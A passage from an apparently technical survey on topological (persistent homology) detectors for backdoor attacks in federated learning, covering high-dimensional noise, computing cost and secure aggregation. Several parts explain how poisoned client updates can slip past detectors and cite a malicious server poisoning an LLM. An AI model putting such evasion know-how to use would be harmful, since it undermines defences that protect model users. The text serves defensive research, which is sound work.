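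A detector does not have to stop every attack by itself. Fenaux and colleagues argue that outlier tests stop large deviations, while fine-tuning the global model on a little clean data removes the weak backdoors that small deviations leave behind. Their three best combinations of the two withstood the fully informed attacker in every setting they tested. A topological test could replace the outlier test, but only if it catches every deviation large enough to leave a backdoor that fine-tuning cannot remove. The server would also need clean data, about 2,000 images in their main setting.

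### Noise in high dimensions hides the shape

Even without an attacker, random variation can hide the shape of a point cloud in high dimensions. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) placed 1,000 points on a circle of radius 1 and added noise to every coordinate. In two dimensions, noise mostly makes the loop fill in earlier. In 50 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per coordinate, persistent homology could no longer distinguish the circle from accidental loops.

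The reason is that every dimension adds noise to the distances, while the circle occupies only two of them. If two points are really a distance D apart, and each of d coordinates has independent noise with standard deviation σ, their squared distance becomes on average

D² + 2dσ²

With σ = 0.25, the square root of this average changes as follows.

| Dimensions | Points at the same place on the circle | Points on opposite sides |
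|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 2.06 |
| 50 | 2.50 | 3.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 353.553 | 353.559 |

In 50 dimensions, opposite points are only 1.28 times as far apart as points that should coincide. Most pairs therefore join within a narrow range of thresholds, and the loop fills in soon after it forms.

Client updates have far more dimensions. Suppose two honest updates to the model with 1,663,370 weights differ only through independent noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight in each update. The updates are then about 1.82 apart. If an attacker adds a change of length 0.5, its distance from an honest client rises to about 1.89, or 4% more. With only independent noise, this would still stand out, because the honest distances would vary by only a few tenths of a percent. But differences in the clients' data can easily change distances by more than 4%. The attacker's extra distance would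 then look like ordinary variation, and its H0 bar would hardly differ from the others.

A theorem in *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* covers the case closest to client updates, where the number of points is fixed and the number of dimensions d grows. If the noise in each coordinate has variance ν, the bottleneck error in the H0 diagram grows like √(2νd)/2, with thresholds measured as full distances between points. For the noise in the last example, this is about 0.9. The loops in the diagram move to higher thresholds as d grows, but their persistence stays bounded, so they no longer describe the original shape. This is consistent with the stability theorem, because the noise moves each point by about √(νd), which also grows.

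Compressing the data first helps only partly. The same paper proves that a normalised form of principal component analysis keeps the error bounded as the dimension grows. But the error can still be large, and the proof shows that noise dominates the compressed points. The method also requires knowing the true number of relevant dimensions, which Damrich and colleagues consider unrealistic in practice.

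They recommend changing the distance instead. Their method links each point to its nearest neighbours and measures how easily a random walk along the links gets from one point to another. Because the walk can take many routes, a few misleading links matter less. These distances recovered the noisy circle in 50 dimensions and generally gave the clearest loops in six sets of gene-activity data from single cells. HDBSCAN's adjusted distance was only modestly better than ordinary distance.

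This remedy needs many points, and Damrich and colleagues found that it worked well on some shapes only with dense sampling. One of their examples links each point to its 15 nearest neighbours, which is impossible with ten clients. Using fewer links would still leave only ten points to describe the shape. The method therefore suits the neurons of a network or the records in a dataset better than the updates of a typical round.

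## Computing cost and compatibility with secure aggregation

More points can make a shape easier to recognise, but they also make it more expensive to compute. The program first measures the distance between every two points. For n points with d coordinates each, this takes about

n(n − 1)/2 · d

multiplications. The program then builds the filtration and finds the bars. The cost of this part doesn't depend on d, because the filtration uses only the distances, but it does depend on the number of simplices. H0 needs only the edges. H1 also needs the triangles, and n points form

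n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6

of them. Doubling the number of points therefore makes the distances about four times as expensive but produces about eight times as many triangles.

| Points | Example | Pairs | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | clients in one round | 45 | 120 |
| 100 | clients in a large round | 4,950 | 161,700 |
| 200 | records in a pTopoFL sample | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |
| 1,000 | neurons in a small network | 499,500 | about 166 million |
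| 10,000 | neurons in a larger network | about 50 million | about 167 billion |

### Clients, neurons and weights

Treating clients as points takes little computation even when the model is large. In the main FedGraph tests, ten clients each submit 16,777,216 numbers. Comparing all 45 pairs of clients takes about 755 million multiplications, or roughly a second on an ordinary processor. The homology computation would then involve only 45 edges and 120 triangles, regardless of model size. Memory is a bigger burden. A server that only averages updates can add each one to a running total and then delete it, but a server that compares them has to keep them all. At four bytes per number, the ten updates take up 671 MB.

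When the points are neurons, the number of triangles becomes the problem. The first layer of a standard ResNet18 produces at least 16,384 activations for a 32-by-32-pixel image, and that many points form about 733 billion triangles. Zheng and colleagues used 1,496 neurons per network in their timing tests but do not explain how they chose them.

A small classifier with 1,663,370 weights has about 1.4 trillion pairs of weights, and storing their distances would take 5.5 terabytes. If each weight is a point on a line, the server can avoid this by sorting the weights and computing the gaps between neighbors, since points on a line form no loops. For most other point clouds of this size, the server would have to work with a sample of the points.

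### Ways to reduce the work

The simplest way to reduce computation is to compute only H0, which requires a minimum spanning tree and no triangles. The H0 diagram is still exact, but the detector can no longer use information about loops. This may matter little, because there is little evidence that loops improve detection.

Bauer's program Ripser finds loops with far less computation than the standard method and produces the same diagram. For 1,000 points, the standard method processes about 167 million columns, one for every edge and every triangle. Ripser uses cohomology, an equivalent calculation that goes from edges to triangles, and skips columns whose results are already known, which leaves 499,501. It also recalculates columns as needed instead of storing them all. Bauer did this to save memory, but it also made the program faster, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer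 than simple arithmetic.

Ripser can also match most edges with triangles immediately. In a test with 2,000 points, only 576 of about 1.4 million pairs were loops with nonzero persistence. Shortcuts for the other pairs reduced the running time from 40.3 to 2.4 seconds on a desktop computer. The whole calculation used 97 MB of memory, while a competing program needed 95 seconds and 8 GB. Ripser++, the graphics-processor version described in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020), also uses cohomology to save memory.

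However, Ripser does not readily show which points form a loop. Zheng and colleagues needed this information to trace shortcuts between neurons, so they wrote their own program, which stores the columns explicitly and needs more memory.

Ignoring distances above a cut-off also saves work. By default, Ripser sets the cut-off to the smallest radius at which some point reaches all the others. Beyond that radius, everything forms one piece without holes, so the cut-off doesn't change the result. In the six-client example, this radius is 3.2, the distance from Q to Y. Ripser can ignore the five longer edges because the last bar ends at 3.

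A lower cut-off reduces computation further but can hide the attack. With a cut-off of 2 in the same example, the honest square and the malicious pair never join. The diagram then has two endless bars, and a descriptor that leaves out endless bars misses the gap that revealed the attack. Low cut-offs also make much larger point clouds manageable. Bauer processed 50,000 points from a torus in 117 seconds, using 8 GB of memory.

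Random sampling reduces the number of distances and triangles, but it can miss rare points. If 50 of a client's 5,000 images contain a trigger, a sample of 200 includes two triggered images on average, and about 13% of samples include none. Diagrams also vary from sample to sample, so the detector needs a higher alarm level.

### Reported running times

There are few published timings. Zheng and colleagues report that finding the bars and loops took an average of 28 seconds per network, with a standard deviation of 46 seconds, on one processor core of a machine with 250 GB of memory. Networks with all 558 million simplices took two to two and a half minutes, while one that a cut-off had reduced to 664,494 simplices took less than half a second. These times do not include running the probes through the network or calculating the correlations. At the average speed, one core would take almost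 five minutes for ten submitted models and about 47 minutes for 100. The server could check several models in parallel if it had enough memory.

Chen and colleagues timed FedGraph with 50 clients. The server took 0.75 seconds to compare, cluster and average the updates, against 0.11 seconds for averaging alone. Local training took about three seconds, so the extra 0.64 seconds made the whole round 20% longer. However, each client trained for only two steps. Longer training would not increase the server's extra time, so the overhead would fall to about 3% with 15 steps, the most they allow in their main experiments. Chen and colleagues instead expect the percentage to stay similar with longer training.

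More clients would be a greater problem. Chen and colleagues estimate an overhead of 30% to 40% for 1,000 clients and a billion parameters. Comparing every pair at that scale would take about 24,000 times as many multiplications as in the timed test. At the same speed, this would add more than four hours per round, so the server would need much more hardware or have to compare fewer clients.

Vomo-Donfack and colleagues report no running times for pTopoFL. They say in one place that the homology computation scales quadratically with the number of sampled records, and in another that it scales cubically in the worst case. The quadratic figure fits H0, and the cubic one matches the number of triangles. The standard algorithm's worst case is slower still, since its running time can grow with the cube of the number of simplices. However, Zheng and colleagues note that modern programs come close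 to linear time in practice. The difference hardly matters for pTopoFL's samples of 80 or 200 records. The public record of Ma and Gao's paper gives no running time either.

### What pTopoFL clients send

A pTopoFL client sends 48 numbers in addition to what a FedAvg client sends, because the server still needs the trained models for its averages. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues, however, write that a pTopoFL client sends only the 48 numbers and a weight, while a FedAvg client sends a whole model.

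The data that pTopoFL adds to each client's update is negligible for a neural network with millions of weights, but in the hospital test it is larger than the model itself. A logistic regression with 20 features has 20 coefficients and an intercept, so a FedAvg client sends 21 numbers, while a pTopoFL client sends at least 69.

The claimed privacy benefit has the same problem. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues measure reconstruction risk by dividing the number of values a client sends by the number of values in its dataset. They report that sending descriptors instead of gradients reduces this risk by a factor of 4.5. But for the descriptor they also multiply by 0.1, their estimate of how much information the topological summary discards. Without that factor, the descriptor's 48 numbers would have 2.3 times the risk of the gradient's 21. Even if the estimate is right, the server also receives the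 trained model, so it can still attempt any reconstruction that an ordinary update allows.

### Why secure aggregation hides the points

Secure aggregation would prevent the server from seeing the individual models. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number for each weight. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the sum.

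For example, suppose clients A, B and C have the one-weight updates 2, 5 and −1. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 13, and B and C on 7.

- A sends 2 + 40 − 13 = 29.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 7 = −28.
- C sends −1 + 13 − 7 = 5.

The server adds 29, −28 and 5 to get 6, the correct total, but it can't learn anything about the distances between the updates from the distances between these numbers. Real systems choose the random numbers so that each submission looks random by itself.

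The server then has only one meaningful point per round, the sum, so it has no shape to measure. Simpler defences have the same problem. *Your Neighbors Know* (2026) lists several that need every client's update, for instance to compute pairwise distances. The server also cannot inspect the neurons of each submitted model. It can still examine the global model, as Alipourjeddi and Miri do, but an alarm would not identify the client responsible.

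Secure aggregation also does not guarantee that the server is honest or learns nothing. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports experiments with LLaMA-3.1-8B in which a malicious server extracted enough information from the summed gradients to poison the model.

### Detection without showing the server each update

Clients could send topological descriptors openly and hide only their models. Vomo-Donfack and colleagues suggest that pTopoFL could work with secure aggregation, and its formula allows this. The server would calculate each client's weight from the descriptors, and the client would multiply its model by that weight before hiding it. The server would need a separate sum for each group, so if a group had only one client, the sum would reveal that client's model. The server would also have to trust clients to apply their weights and, as before, to report true descriptors.

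The server could instead collect secure sums from smaller groups and treat each group as a point. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* describes FedGT, which uses group testing to identify malicious clients under secure aggregation. But averaging over a group of ten divides one attacker's deviation by 10 and independent differences between honest clients by only about 3.2, so the attacker stands out about 3.2 times less. Smaller groups reduce this problem but reveal more about each member.

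Homomorphic encryption would let the server compute the distances itself by adding and multiplying encrypted numbers without decrypting them. PEAR, another method in the same paper, computes similarities between encrypted updates and uses them to weight the clients. Encrypted arithmetic is much slower than ordinary arithmetic, so the 755 million multiplications for ten FedGraph clients would take a long time. Clients could first compress their updates with a shared random projection, which roughly preserves distances. But an attacker who knows the projection could make a harmful change that does not show up in the compressed update.

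The filtration requires sorting the distances, and comparing encrypted numbers is harder than multiplying them. Decrypting only the 45 distances and computing the diagram normally would be easier. The server must not hold the decryption key, or it could decrypt the updates too. A second server could hold the key, but the clients would have to trust the two servers not to collude. The decrypted distances would also reveal which clients have similar updates, and therefore probably similar data.

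Trusted hardware would avoid the slow encrypted arithmetic. Clients would send their encrypted updates to an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the server's operator cannot read. The enclave would decrypt the updates, run the whole detector on them, and release only the average of those it accepted. Clients would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program in the enclave, and attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from enclaves by observing their timing or memory use. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested persistent homology on client updates under encryption or in an enclave.

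In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Homomorphically Encrypted Federated Learning*, Mastour, Haidar and colleagues (2026) monitor the finished global model while it is in use instead of inspecting the updates. Their detector looks for "dormant" neurons, which respond weakly to clean inputs but strongly to triggers. They measure normal activation levels on a small clean dataset and use them to set a limit for each class. The detector rejects predictions whose activations exceed that limit.

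In the experiments, the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered inputs, and the detector caught every poisoned image. This detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, since a detector that rejected every image would also achieve it. The method is compatible with encrypted training because it needs only the global model. However, it doesn't identify the malicious client or remove the backdoor, so anyone who uses the model without the detector is still vulnerable.
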